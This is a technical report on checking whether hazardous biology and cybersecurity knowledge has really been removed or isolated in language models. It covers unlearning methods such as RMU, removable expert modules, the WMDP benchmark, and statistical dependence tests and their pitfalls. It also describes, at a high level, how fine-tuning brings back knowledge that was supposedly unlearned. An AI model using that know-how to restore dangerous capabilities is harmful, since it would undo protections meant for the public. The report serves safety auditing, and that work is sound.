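# Verifying that hazardous knowledge is isolated within a network using dependence statistics

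## What is claimed when hazardous knowledge is said to be isolated in a network?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. In doing so, it picks up material that could help someone culture a dangerous virus or break into a computer. Developers have tried to deal with this either by changing the trained model until it stops showing the knowledge, or by keeping the knowledge in one part of the network that they can later delete. Checking whether either method worked is hard, because a model that gives wrong answers about viruses may still contain most of what it would need to give right ones.

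An auditor can check for isolation statistically by running the model on test questions, recording the numbers it computes internally, and measuring whether they vary with the hazardous subject or with the correct answers. If some part of the network shows no such association, the auditor hopes this means the knowledge is not there.

### The parts of a language model

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. There are usually billions of them, and they make up the file that a developer publishes when it "releases the weights". Activations are the numbers that the network computes using those parameters each time it processes a text. Only the parameters persist between prompts, so any knowledge the model retains must be stored in them. Dependence statistics are calculated from activations instead, and this mismatch causes much of the difficulty in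 using them to verify that knowledge is isolated.

Text enters the network in pieces called tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token gets a vector, a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, give the standard account of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer layer contains two kinds of machinery. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "it" can take in something from a noun ten words back. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately, and much of the recall of facts seems to happen there. Both add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in place. After layer $\ell$ the vector is therefore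 a running total,

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the bare token and the two terms in the sum are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP at layer $k$. This running total is the residual stream. What one component adds at layer 5 is still in the total at layer 30 unless something in between cancels it, so a part of the network that stores no virology at all may carry plenty of it, having received it from further up.

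Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP in each layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token and activates only the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is a weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of three models that Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked with in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, has 40 layers, each with 256 experts. Eight of these are active for any one token, alongside a shared expert that handles every token. Jin and colleagues point out that ordinary training leaves hazardous and general knowledge mixed across the original experts. Experts are useful for isolation because a developer can delete one, along with its router entry, without changing the other parameters.

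In this report, a component is any designated part of a network, from a single attention head to a whole layer or an added module. The designated module is the component, or set of components, that supposedly holds the hazardous knowledge. The remainder is everything else in the network. Ablation means setting a component to zero or deleting it, and measuring what the model can still do.

### Unlearning and compartmentalization

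Unlearning originally meant removing the influence of particular training data without retraining the model from scratch, according to *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026). The term is now used more loosely for language models. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) defines it as modifying the parameters to "eliminate or suppress" specific knowledge. Unlearning uses a forget set, the data whose knowledge should be removed, and a retain set, the data whose knowledge should be kept.

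The "or" in that definition allows for several different kinds of method. *Position* (2026) reviews the work published under that name and finds methods that lower the probability of certain outputs, methods that edit single facts, and filters that leave the parameters unchanged. In general, none of these produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the data.

A widely used example is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It fine-tunes the model (continues its training on a modest amount of new text) with two goals added together. On hazardous text, it pushes the activations at one chosen layer toward a fixed random direction, so that later layers can extract little from them. On harmless text, it penalizes any drift from the original activations. RMU reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on hazardous biology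 questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%, and lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, by one point. Because the updates change only three layers, Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

In compartmentalization, the developer chooses where in the network the knowledge will be stored, trains the model so that it collects there, and then deletes or withholds that part. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) gives a harmless example, storing knowledge of the Harry Potter books in a "sink" that can be turned on or off. Given the first words of the first book, the model with the sink on writes a continuation that mentions Hogwarts and Madame Maxime. With the sink off, the model still writes coherently, but its continuation shows no trace of the books, and its prediction error on them matches that of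 a model retrained without them.

The main methods for isolating hazardous knowledge are gradient routing, its descendants SGTM and GRAM, and REX. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced gradient routing in *Gradient Routing* (2024). *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) introduced SGTM, and Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues introduced GRAM in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). Jin and colleagues use REX to move knowledge that a finished model already has into newly added experts.

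The two approaches can be combined. After deleting the added experts, Jin and colleagues apply light RMU to the remaining network, because some of the hazardous knowledge remains in the original experts and in parts that relocation doesn't change, such as attention. A model treated only with unlearning has no designated module, so the whole network is treated as the remainder.

### Four claims under one word

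"Isolated" can mean at least four things. The division and the names are this report's own, and papers in the field often conflate two or more of these meanings.

1. The information claim: activations in the remainder carry no usable information about the hazardous answers.
2. The pathway claim: no route through the remainder lets the model turn a hazardous question into its correct answer.
3. The removal claim: the capability is gone once the designated module is deleted (or, for an unlearned model, once the unlearning is done).
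4. The durability claim: after deletion, the capability returns no faster than it would in a model that never learned it.

A hypothetical model shows how one of these claims can hold while another fails. The model has twenty layers, and its developer has tried to put all its knowledge of a certain family of toxins into a removable expert at layer 12. Intact, the model gets 80% of four-choice toxin questions right. Without the expert it gets 25%, and rephrasing the questions or asking for written answers does not help, so the removal claim holds.

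The developer then trains a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, on layer 8, and it picks the right option 65% of the time. Layer 8 comes before the expert, so the information did not come from the expert. The early layers had evidently learned enough about toxins to identify the right option, and the expert converted that information into an answer. The information claim therefore fails. The pathway claim still holds, because nothing in the remaining layers performs that conversion. The durability claim fails, because anyone who fine-tunes the model has to rebuild only the conversion step. For example, fifty training steps might bring the score back to 75%, while a model never trained on the subject would need thousands.

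The removal claim can also be true when the pathway claim is false. Suppose the remainder contains a complete route to the answer, but one that works only at the signal strength the expert's presence produces. Deleting the expert changes the scale of the input to later layers, so the route fails and the score is again 25%. The removal claim is true of that exact deletion, but multiplying one layer's output by a constant would bring the answers back.

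Results from real models weakly suggest a further combination, in which the knowledge is hard to detect in the activations but can still be recovered. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of models that had gone through RMU, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. Jin and colleagues applied RMU to Qwen3.5, which lowered its score on hazardous biology from 83.2% to 44.1%. They then fine-tuned it on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, with the life-science portions removed, and the score rose to 78.3%. These results don't show both effects in the same model, the 44.1% score suggests that the removal was incomplete to begin with, and a linear probe can miss information that is present. Still, they are a reason to be wary of concluding that knowledge is gone from the parameters because it is hard to detect in the activations.

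Two other papers draw related distinctions. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks unlearning in three levels. At the lowest, the model only stops producing the forbidden outputs under standard prompts. At the middle level, its internal representations of the material are weaker, and at the highest, it behaves like a model trained from scratch without the forget set. The highest level is close to the durability claim. However, the ranking suggests a fixed order, and the invented model doesn't fit any single level because its capability is thoroughly gone by one standard and barely affected by another. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) distinguishes outputs from hidden representations. Its analysis assigns the two to different parts of the model, so changes near the output can remove almost all visible sign of the sensitive content from the answers while the amount encoded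 earlier in the model stays above a fixed minimum.

A toy case from Cloud and colleagues illustrates the information claim. They trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and redraw them from those numbers, arranging the training so that digits 0 to 4 would use the first half of the code and 5 to 9 the second. They then trained a separate decoder on the second half alone. It redrew 5 to 9 well, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same blur every time. This is what we would expect if the second half lacked information about 0 to 4, and it is easy to check here because the code is small and we know exactly what to look for. Even so, the test shows only that this decoder, with this training, could not recover digits 0 to 4 from that half.

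### Who needs the check

A developer who releases weights has the strictest requirements, because nobody can recall the copies and anyone who has one can alter it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, call this the defining challenge of open-weight model safety and note that a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer consistently undo existing protections. The removal claim is therefore of little use to such a developer without the durability claim.

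A weaker claim of isolation can be enough for a company that keeps its model's weights private and sells access. Li and colleagues excluded fine-tuning after unlearning from their threat model because such a company can always apply unlearning last, just before it serves the model. They also proposed serving an unlearned model to the public and an unrestricted one to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals.

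Roland and colleagues extend this idea to a developer who offers several capability profiles, each with a different set of capabilities. The gold standard would be to train a separate model for every profile on data without the unwanted subjects, but this is prohibitively expensive at the largest scale. Modules that the developer can switch off are meant to approximate it at a lower cost. *Safin-1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, applies this approach to a 35-billion-parameter model, with one set of removable experts for both biology and cybersecurity. The laboratory keeps the full model for authorized users and intends the version without those experts for the public. For each update, it puts the experts back, trains the whole model, and removes them again. Any update could write hazardous knowledge into the rest of the model, so a developer working this way would need a test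 inexpensive enough to repeat every time.

### WMDP, the usual yardstick

Most of the work discussed here measures hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published along with RMU. The benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry, which leaves 1,987 on cybersecurity. Publishing dangerous questions would be a hazard, so the experts wrote questions about precursors, neighbors and components of hazardous knowledge, and removed whatever they judged sensitive. In the usual procedure, the model is given the question and options, and its answer is the letter from A to D to which it assigns the highest probability.

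Recent open models do well on it. The same report lists Llama 4 Maverick at 86.4% on biology and 76.5% on chemistry. Cybersecurity scores are lower, between 50.8% and 58.9% for the unmodified models that Jin and colleagues started from.

According to Li and colleagues, a low score suggests that the model lacks the knowledge for serious misuse, but a high score does not show that the model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows in the right sequence. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly cautions that the test behind its chemistry results does not cover whether a model would assist in a live exchange or could use its knowledge in a task with many steps.

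Some evidence supports using the benchmark as a proxy. Its developers withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Zephyr-7B scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after RMU. The benchmark also detects knowledge that a test of willingness to answer would miss. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), an intervention taught a small Qwen model to refuse hazardous requests but removed little of its knowledge. The model's compliance with open-ended hazardous requests fell by 91.4%, while its WMDP cybersecurity score fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%.

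The first of two faults that matter for judging isolation is that some questions can be answered without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% in biology, and that three other language models could guess the answers to 405 of the 1,273 questions from the options alone. A score of 40% after deletion might therefore come from remaining knowledge of virology or from test-taking skill. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 questions and made a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

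The second fault is that the forget set may not contain the knowledge the benchmark tests. Unlearning experiments usually use the texts that accompany WMDP as their forget set, assuming that these texts contain the answers to its questions. *SHRED* (2026) tested this by searching the texts for any longish word from each correct answer. It found one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones, and many of the matches were coincidental. A module that collected everything in those texts could therefore still leave many WMDP answers in the rest of the network.

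### What it means for two things to depend on each other

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. For quantities $X$ and $Y$ with averages $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$, it is the average of $(X-\bar X)(Y-\bar Y)$. A household's gas use and the outdoor temperature have a negative covariance, because gas use tends to be above average on days when the temperature is below average. The size of the covariance depends on the units used to measure gas and temperature.

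Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two quantities' standard deviations, so it has no units and lies between −1 and 1. The correlation between height and shoe size is the same in inches as in centimeters.

Independence is stronger than zero correlation. Two quantities are independent if knowing one doesn't help you predict the other at all, as with a person's height and the last digit of their phone number. Uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. For example, a house with electric heating and air conditioning uses a lot of electricity in both cold and hot weather, so its use over a year might show no correlation with temperature, even though knowing the temperature would help you a good deal in predicting it.

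Conditional independence involves a third quantity. For example, schoolchildren with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older. Among children of the same age, the association disappears or nearly disappears. The association across the whole school is a marginal dependence, which holds when nothing else is fixed. Any association that remained among children of the same age would be a partial dependence.

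An intervention, such as ablating part of a network, changes the world, while the others only describe it. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause it.

Inside a model, one of the two quantities is usually the activation of some component across a set of prompts. The other may be the topic (whether the prompt is hazardous or ordinary) or the correct answer. The choice matters a great deal because the information claim concerns answers, and a component can register the topic but contain no information about the answer. The word "virus" in a question is present in the residual stream from the start, so nearly any component that processes the question can register the topic. If the answers come from WMDP, the benchmark's faults also affect the measurement. For example, a component that tracks which option is longest will show dependence on the correct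 letter even if it holds no knowledge of biology.

A dependence test is appealing partly because it needs only forward passes, meaning ordinary runs of the model on test prompts with the activations recorded. The fine-tuning attacks that O'Brien and colleagues used to test durability each took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and they needed 305 million tokens of hazardous-domain text. A dependence test also provides evidence from inside the network, which would be useful because isolation is a claim of absence. In their survey, Barez and colleagues observe that behavioral tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent, because the right prompt may not have been tried. But they also count internal evidence of this kind as correlational until somebody intervenes on the network. A component whose activations follow the hazardous answers may be producing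 them, or it may only reflect activity elsewhere in the network.

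## How do marginal and partial dependence bear on whether a component mediates a capability?

Doctors and economists also have to distinguish causes from associations, often where an experiment would be impossible or too expensive. Causal structure learning, also called causal discovery, is the branch of statistics that studies which causal connections we can infer from associations alone, and under what assumptions.

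A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another. If a designated module works as its developer intended, it mediates between the hazardous question and the correct answer. Under the pathway claim, it is also the only route from the question to the answer.

### Causal graphs and the PC algorithm

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow for each direct effect, and following the arrows never leads back to the start. A variable M can link two others, A and B, in these ways:

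| Arrangement | Arrows | Are A and B associated? | Are they associated given M? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A → M → B | Yes | No |
| Fork | A ← M → B | Yes | No |
| Collider | A → M ← B | No | Yes |

Foot size and reading ability in schoolchildren form a fork, with age as the common cause. An example of a chain is a cold week raising a household's gas use, which raises its bill. Among weeks with the same gas use, knowing the temperature doesn't help predict the bill. A car's failure to start is a collider, because either a flat battery or an empty fuel tank will cause it. These two faults occur independently, but among cars that won't start, finding that the battery is fine makes an empty tank much more likely.

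A larger graph may have many paths between two variables, and a rule called d-separation determines which of them can transmit an association. *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) gives the standard version. Conditioning on a set of variables S blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider in S, or a collider when neither it nor any of its direct or indirect effects is in S. If S blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them.

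The Markov condition is the assumption that variables d-separated by a set S in the graph are independent given S in the data. An auditor who tests for isolation infers a missing connection from an independence in the data, which requires the converse assumption, faithfulness. Faithfulness can fail, for example when effects along two routes cancel.

The PC algorithm, which takes its name from the first names of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, puts this reasoning into a procedure. Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control*, set out its steps:

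1. Join every pair of variables with an edge.
2. Test each pair for marginal independence, and delete the edge if the test accepts it.
3. Test the surviving pairs again, conditioning on one neighboring variable, then on two, and so on. Delete an edge the first time a test accepts independence.
4. Use the record of which variables separated which pairs to identify colliders, and from these work out the direction of some of the arrows.

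So for each pair of variables, PC searches for a set of other variables that "screens off" one from the other, as *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (2012) puts it. If PC finds one such set, it removes the edge between the pair, because under faithfulness no set can screen off two directly connected variables. The result is correct if the Markov and faithfulness assumptions hold and every test result is correct.

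Real tests make errors, and PC treats a failure to detect dependence as independence. Jahn and colleagues note that tests requiring strong evidence of dependence can therefore produce very sparse graphs. This default is awkward for checking isolation, because an auditor with too few prompts would delete more edges, and the module would appear better isolated.

### A module, a bystander and an answer

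Suppose that H is how far a prompt calls for hazardous knowledge, on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. C is the activation of the designated module, R is the activation of a component in the remainder, and Y is how strongly the model favors the correct answer. They are related by

$$C = 0.8H + e_C, \qquad R = 0.8H + e_R, \qquad Y = C + e_Y,$$

where the $e$ terms are independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The noise in C and R has variance 0.36, which gives each of them a total variance of 1. The noise in Y has variance 1, so Y has variance 2.

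Deleting the remainder, R, would leave Y unchanged, while deleting C would leave only noise in Y. R and Y still have a covariance of 0.64 and a correlation of 0.45, because both respond to H. The correlation between C and Y is 0.71. An auditor who looked only at marginal dependence would conclude that R takes part in answering hazardous questions. The association between R and Y is real and could help someone predict when the model will answer correctly, but it isn't evidence against the pathway claim.

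Conditioning on C gives the right result. For Gaussian variables the covariance that remains is

$$\text{Cov}(R,Y \mid C) = \text{Cov}(R,Y) - \frac{\text{Cov}(R,C)\,\text{Cov}(C,Y)}{\text{Var}(C)} = 0.64 - \frac{0.64 \times 1}{1} = 0.$$

In the graph, the only path between R and Y is R ← H → C → Y, and conditioning on C blocks it. If R directly affected the answer Y, the two would remain dependent given C. For example, if $Y = C + 0.217R + e_Y$, their covariance given C would be 0.128.

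PC recovers the connections in this example. Every pair is marginally dependent, so PC removes no edges in the first round. Conditioning on H then separates C from R and R from Y, and conditioning on C separates H from Y. The remaining path, R – H – C – Y, contains no collider, so PC can't determine the direction of any edge. Four graphs fit the data equally well, and in one of them the answer causes the module's activity, which causes the prompt to be hazardous. We can rule that one out only because we know that the prompt comes first.

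### Partial correlation and the precision matrix

Real networks have many components, and an auditor may want to condition on all the others at once. The usual method is to put the covariances of all the variables into a matrix $\Sigma$ and invert it. The inverse, $\Omega = \Sigma^{-1}$, is the precision matrix. The partial correlation of variables $i$ and $j$ given all the rest is

$$\rho_{ij\cdot\text{rest}} = -\frac{\Omega_{ij}}{\sqrt{\Omega_{ii}\,\Omega_{jj}}}.$$

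For C, R and Y, in that order, the two matrices are

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.64 & 1 \\ 0.64 & 1 & 0.64 \\ 1 & 0.64 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Omega \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.69 & -1.08 & -1 \\ -1.08 & 1.69 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every entry of the covariance matrix is nonzero, but the precision matrix's entry for R and Y is zero. Its entry for C and R is nonzero, although neither affects the other, because their common cause, H, is missing from the list. If H were included, that entry would be zero too.

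If the variables are jointly Gaussian, an entry in the precision matrix is zero exactly when the two variables are independent given the others. This doesn't hold in general. In *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models*, Loh and Wainwright (2013) worked through cases with binary variables, which are common in this setting, such as whether a prompt is hazardous, whether an expert is active, or whether an answer is right. When they connected four binary variables in a row, the precision matrix had zeros for exactly the pairs that were independent given the others. They then joined the ends to make a ring. Opposite corners are independent given the other two variables, so two pairs would have had zeros if the Gaussian rule held, but the matrix had none.

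Loh and Wainwright also proved that, for binary variables, the entry for a pair is zero whenever a single other variable separates the two, so the whole matrix is reliable for any graph without loops. They could restore one of the ring's missing zeros by adding the product of two opposite corners as a fifth variable, but choosing the right products requires knowing the graph in advance. The example with H, C, R and Y would still hold for binary variables, since its graph is a simple path. A transformer has many parallel routes, so its graph has many loops, and an auditor who used binary variables could find nonzero partial correlations between components that are conditionally independent.

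### Measurement error in the module

The zero for R and Y also depends on measuring C perfectly. Suppose that the auditor sees only $C' = C + m$, where $m$ is independent noise with variance 0.25. The covariances with R and Y don't change, but the variance in the denominator rises to 1.25:

$$\text{Cov}(R,Y \mid C') = 0.64 - \frac{0.64 \times 1}{1.25} = 0.128.$$

This is a false alarm, but the real second route with strength 0.217 produced the same number when the auditor measured C perfectly. The two situations call for opposite verdicts on the pathway claim, and the partial covariance can't distinguish them. Collecting more prompts doesn't help, because the false alarm corresponds to a partial correlation of about 0.14, which a standard test would usually miss with 100 prompts but almost certainly detect with the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP.

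The proportion of the original covariance that remains after conditioning equals the proportion of the measured variance that is noise, here 0.25/1.25, or 20%. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2017) derive a general formula for a fork with a noisy middle variable in *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error*. As the noise grows, the partial correlation rises from zero toward the marginal correlation, so conditioning has less and less effect. The noisy variable's correlations also shrink toward zero. In the example, once the noise variance exceeds about 1.44, the bystander correlates more strongly with the answer than the module does.

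The tolerable amount of noise depends on the sample. In an example from *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (2018), noise that made up about a quarter of the measured variance was enough to hide a true conditional independence at a sample size of 100. Such errors can make an algorithm delete, insert or reverse edges.

Software records a language model's activations without measurement error, but an auditor generally has to summarize a module's output to condition on it, because the output is a vector of perhaps thousands of numbers at every token. The summary might be the vector's length, its average over the prompt, or the score of a probe. Whatever the summary leaves out acts much like $m$. If the module passes on the answer in a direction that the summary misses, conditioning on the summary won't screen off the bystanders. A crude summary therefore tends to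 make well-isolated knowledge look as though it has spread outside the module.

### Conditioning on a later component

Conditioning on as much as possible is not a safe way to avoid the problem, because it can create dependence that wasn't there. For example, a component D in the last layers might take in both the bystander's signal R and the emerging answer Y, so that $D = R + Y + e_D$, where $e_D$ is noise with variance 1. D is then a collider on the path R → D ← Y, and conditioning on it can create dependence between R and Y.

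Given C alone, R and Y have zero covariance. Given both C and D, their covariance is −0.23 and their partial correlation is −0.43, nearly as large in magnitude as their marginal correlation of 0.45. This happens for the same reason as with the car that won't start. If we know that D is high and R is low, then Y is probably high.

The precision matrix conditions on everything, so it falls into this trap automatically. Jahn and colleagues give a formula that shows how. For a linear model with independent noise, let $a_{ji}$ be the direct effect of $i$ on a later variable $j$, and let $v_j$ be the variance of $j$'s noise. Then

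$$\Omega_{ij} = \sum_{k} \frac{a_{ki}\,a_{kj}}{v_k} - \frac{a_{ji}}{v_j},$$

where the sum covers every variable $k$ that both $i$ and $j$ affect directly. R has no direct effect on Y, so the last term is zero, but their common effect D contributes $1 \times 1/1 = 1$. The partial correlation of R and Y given H, C and D comes out at −0.36. The formula also allows for the opposite error, since a direct effect and the contributions of common effects can cancel and leave a zero where a connection exists.

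Colliders of this kind occur throughout a transformer. The residual stream is a running total of the outputs of earlier components, so it is a common effect of all of them. An auditor who conditions on the residual stream at layer 30 to "control for the rest of the network" may create associations between unrelated components in layers 1 to 29.

### What changes when the wiring is known

Statisticians developed these methods for systems whose connections they could not observe. In a language model we know all the connections, and they are dense, because the residual stream links each component to every later one. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, which gives 507,904 pairs in which an earlier head can directly affect a later one. If PC deleted an edge between two such heads, the deletion would be wrong as a description of the wiring, but it might still be right in the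 weaker sense that the connection carries nothing relevant on these prompts. Isolation depends on which connections carry the capability.

Knowing the order of the layers helps a lot because, as Uhler and colleagues point out, finding the graph reduces to ordinary hypothesis tests when the order of the variables is known. The analyst tests each variable against each earlier one, conditioning only on the other earlier variables. This avoids conditioning on a collider like D, and the order determines the direction of every arrow.

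A harder problem is that the theory relies on C and R having independent noise, as they did in the example, but a network adds no noise. In an ordinary forward pass, every activation is an exact function of the prompt. The example's noise would correspond to everything about the prompt except how hazardous it is, and this variation need not be independent across components because they all respond to the same prompt. If the auditor conditioned on the full residual stream just before R, R would have no variation left, and its partial correlation with anything would be undefined.

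If the auditor conditions on less, R and Y may share some of the leftover variation. Option length, which reveals some WMDP answers, could cause this. Suppose R tracks the length of the correct option, and another component makes the model favor long options. Then $e_R$ and $e_Y$ are correlated. If their covariance is 0.1, the covariance of R and Y given C is also 0.1, even though C is measured perfectly and R has no effect on Y.

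### Bottlenecks and the rank of a covariance matrix

Developers who compartmentalize a network hope that hazardous answers will pass through one narrow module. *Trek separation for Gaussian graphical models* (Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma, 2010) presents a theorem that relates the width of such a bottleneck to a property of covariances. This approach avoids some of the problems with conditioning.

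A trek between two variables is a pair of directed paths from the same source, one to each variable. Either path may have no arrows, so a directed path from one variable to the other is also a trek. In a linear model, the covariance of two variables is the sum of the contributions from all treks between them. Each trek contributes the noise variance of its source multiplied by the effects along both paths. R and Y have one trek, R ← H → C → Y, which contributes $1 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 1 = 0.64$. C and Y have two treks. The one that starts at H contributes 0.64 and the one that starts at C contributes 0.36, for a covariance of 1. A path through a collider isn't a trek, so it contributes nothing.

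Now take two groups of variables, $A$ and $B$, and form the matrix $\Sigma_{A,B}$ of covariances between members of $A$ and members of $B$. The rank of this matrix is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. A pair of sets $(S_A, S_B)$ trek-separates the groups if every trek between them has a member of $S_A$ on its $A$ side or a member of $S_B$ on its $B$ side. According to the theorem,

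$$\text{rank}(\Sigma_{A,B}) \le \min\left(|S_A| + |S_B|\right),$$

where the minimum covers all pairs that trek-separate $A$ from $B$, and the two sides are equal except for special coincidences among the effects. In plain terms, the rank gives the size of the narrowest bottleneck between the two groups. Sullivant and colleagues show that d-separation is a special case, and that there are graphs where a single "choke point" forces the rank down to one although no conditional independence would reveal it.

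In the running example, let the auditor measure the answer in two ways, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, perhaps as the scores of two technical terms that belong in a correct reply. If both depend only on C, plus noise, then the covariances of C and R with the two measures are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0.64 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 1, because the second row is a multiple of the first. If R also feeds $Y_2$ with strength 0.5, the matrix becomes

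$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1.32 \\ 0.64 & 1.14 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 2 and so reveals the second route.

Unlike partial correlation, this test is unaffected by the error that caused the false alarm of 0.128. Replacing C with the noisy C′ changes neither matrix, because independent noise in C′ has no covariance with the answers.

For a real module, the auditor might take many features of the prompts as $A$ and the scores of many possible answer words as $B$. If the module can pass on only 20 numbers but the matrix has rank 50, some other route must be contributing. A rank of 20 or less would be weaker evidence that the module is the only route, because the prompts themselves might limit the rank. If they differ only in how hazardous they are, H itself is a choke point and the rank is 1 whatever the network does. The test would also miss a second route that affected every answer's score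 in the same proportion as the module.

In practice, both groups must have more members than the module has numbers to pass on, which for a wide expert could mean hundreds or thousands. Sampling error alone will give almost any measured matrix full rank, so the auditor has to decide which patterns are too weak to count. The most serious difficulty is that the theorem assumes linear effects. Suppose the module passes on a single number $c$, and later layers compute both $c$ and $c^2$ from it. If the prompt features include H and H², the matrix has rank 2, even though everything passed through one number. Transformers are nonlinear throughout, so a high rank doesn't by itself prove that there is a second route.

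### Tests on systems with known wiring

Researchers have tested partial correlation on simulated neurons, where they can check the results because they know every connection. *Simple connectome inference from partial correlation statistics in calcium imaging* (Sutera, Joly and colleagues, 2014) describes the method that won a public competition to recover the wiring of 1,000 simulated neurons with about 15,000 connections. The data imitated calcium imaging, in which neurons light up when active, and covered 179,500 time points.

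They ranked all pairs of neurons by partial correlation and compared the ranking with the real wiring. A randomly chosen connected pair ranked above a randomly chosen unconnected pair about 94% of the time, compared with 89% for ordinary correlation. These percentages understate the difference, because only about 1.5% of possible connections existed and a good ranking has to put those few near the top. On a measure of precision that accounts for this, partial correlation scored about 0.40 and ordinary correlation about 0.15, while guessing would score about 0.015. Partial correlation is symmetric, so it couldn't show which neuron in a pair affected the other.

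Cleaning the recordings mattered more than the choice of statistic. On the raw signals, partial correlation scored about 0.07 on the same measure, worse than ordinary correlation on cleaned signals. This is consistent with the theory of measurement error. The winning version also had settings tuned to the competition's data, and Sutera and colleagues believe it overfitted the simulator.

More recent methods do even better on simulated neurons. In *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* (2026), the correlation between true and reconstructed connection strengths was 0.86 for excitatory connections and 0.99 for inhibitory ones.

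These successes probably don't carry over to language models. Few of the possible connections between the simulated neurons existed, so there was a sparse pattern to find. The simulations also had about 180 observations per neuron, whereas the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per token and WMDP has 1,273 biology questions. With one activation vector per question, the covariance matrix can't be inverted without further assumptions. *Connectivity Inference from Neural Recording Data* (2017), a review, also warns that partial correlation has the same problem as ordinary correlation when outside inputs drive the neurons, and in a language model the prompt drives all the activations.

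Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, directly compared the wiring between attention heads with their activity. From the weights, they calculated how strongly each head's output could feed into each later head. They then ran the model on ordinary text, recorded the size of each head's output at every token, and correlated these sizes across heads after removing the part explained by the size of the residual stream at the start of the network. If activity followed wiring, the connection strengths would correlate strongly with these activity correlations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the two was 0.075 overall, falling from 0.173 in the first third of the layers to 0.011 in the last. In two smaller models, it was −0.03 overall for GPT-2 Small and 0.00 for Pythia-160M.

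Heads in the same layer are an even clearer case, because they run in parallel and can't affect each other, yet their activity was correlated. The average size of the correlation was 0.36 for heads that share some of their weights and 0.18 for those that don't. These heads are bystanders to one another, as R is to C, and subtracting one summary of their shared input didn't remove the association.

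Correlations did recover some information about what components do. In GPT-2 Small, earlier researchers had used interventions to find 26 heads that together identify who receives something in a sentence, and had assigned each a role. Grouping heads by correlated activity alone partly reproduced these roles. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was about 0.4, against 0.05 for a network with random weights and 0.17 with shuffled role labels. Li, Han and colleagues therefore recommend using correlations to suggest hypotheses and interventions to draw causal conclusions. An auditor checking isolation could use correlated activity to choose which components in the remainder to examine more closely.

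### Predictive neurons with many stand-ins

Researchers often locate a capability by training a sparse probe, a classifier that may use only a few neurons, and treating the neurons it selects as the place where the capability resides. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on "hallucination neurons", which earlier researchers had linked to a model's tendency to make up facts. They used three sets of factual questions and two small models, Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, each with 348,160 candidate neurons. For training, they kept only questions that the model got either right all ten times or wrong all ten times.

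The probes selected between two and ten neurons and predicted well. The probe for Gemma ranked a hallucinated answer above a correct one 97% of the time on biomedical questions, 81% on general trivia, and only 63% on a set of web questions.

However, the selected neurons were far from unique. Of the 22 selected in Gemma across the three question sets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the selection. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the probe on resampled versions of the same data, the selections overlapped only moderately. On average, two selections shared between 45% and 69% of the neurons that appeared in at least one of them. They also fitted a probe with a different penalty, which spreads weight across correlated neurons instead of concentrating it on one. Its top-ranked neurons included at most a quarter of the original selection, and none of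 it on the web questions.

The probes for the biomedical and web questions shared no neurons, yet each could detect hallucinations on the other's questions. The information was evidently spread over many neurons, and each probe used only a few of them.

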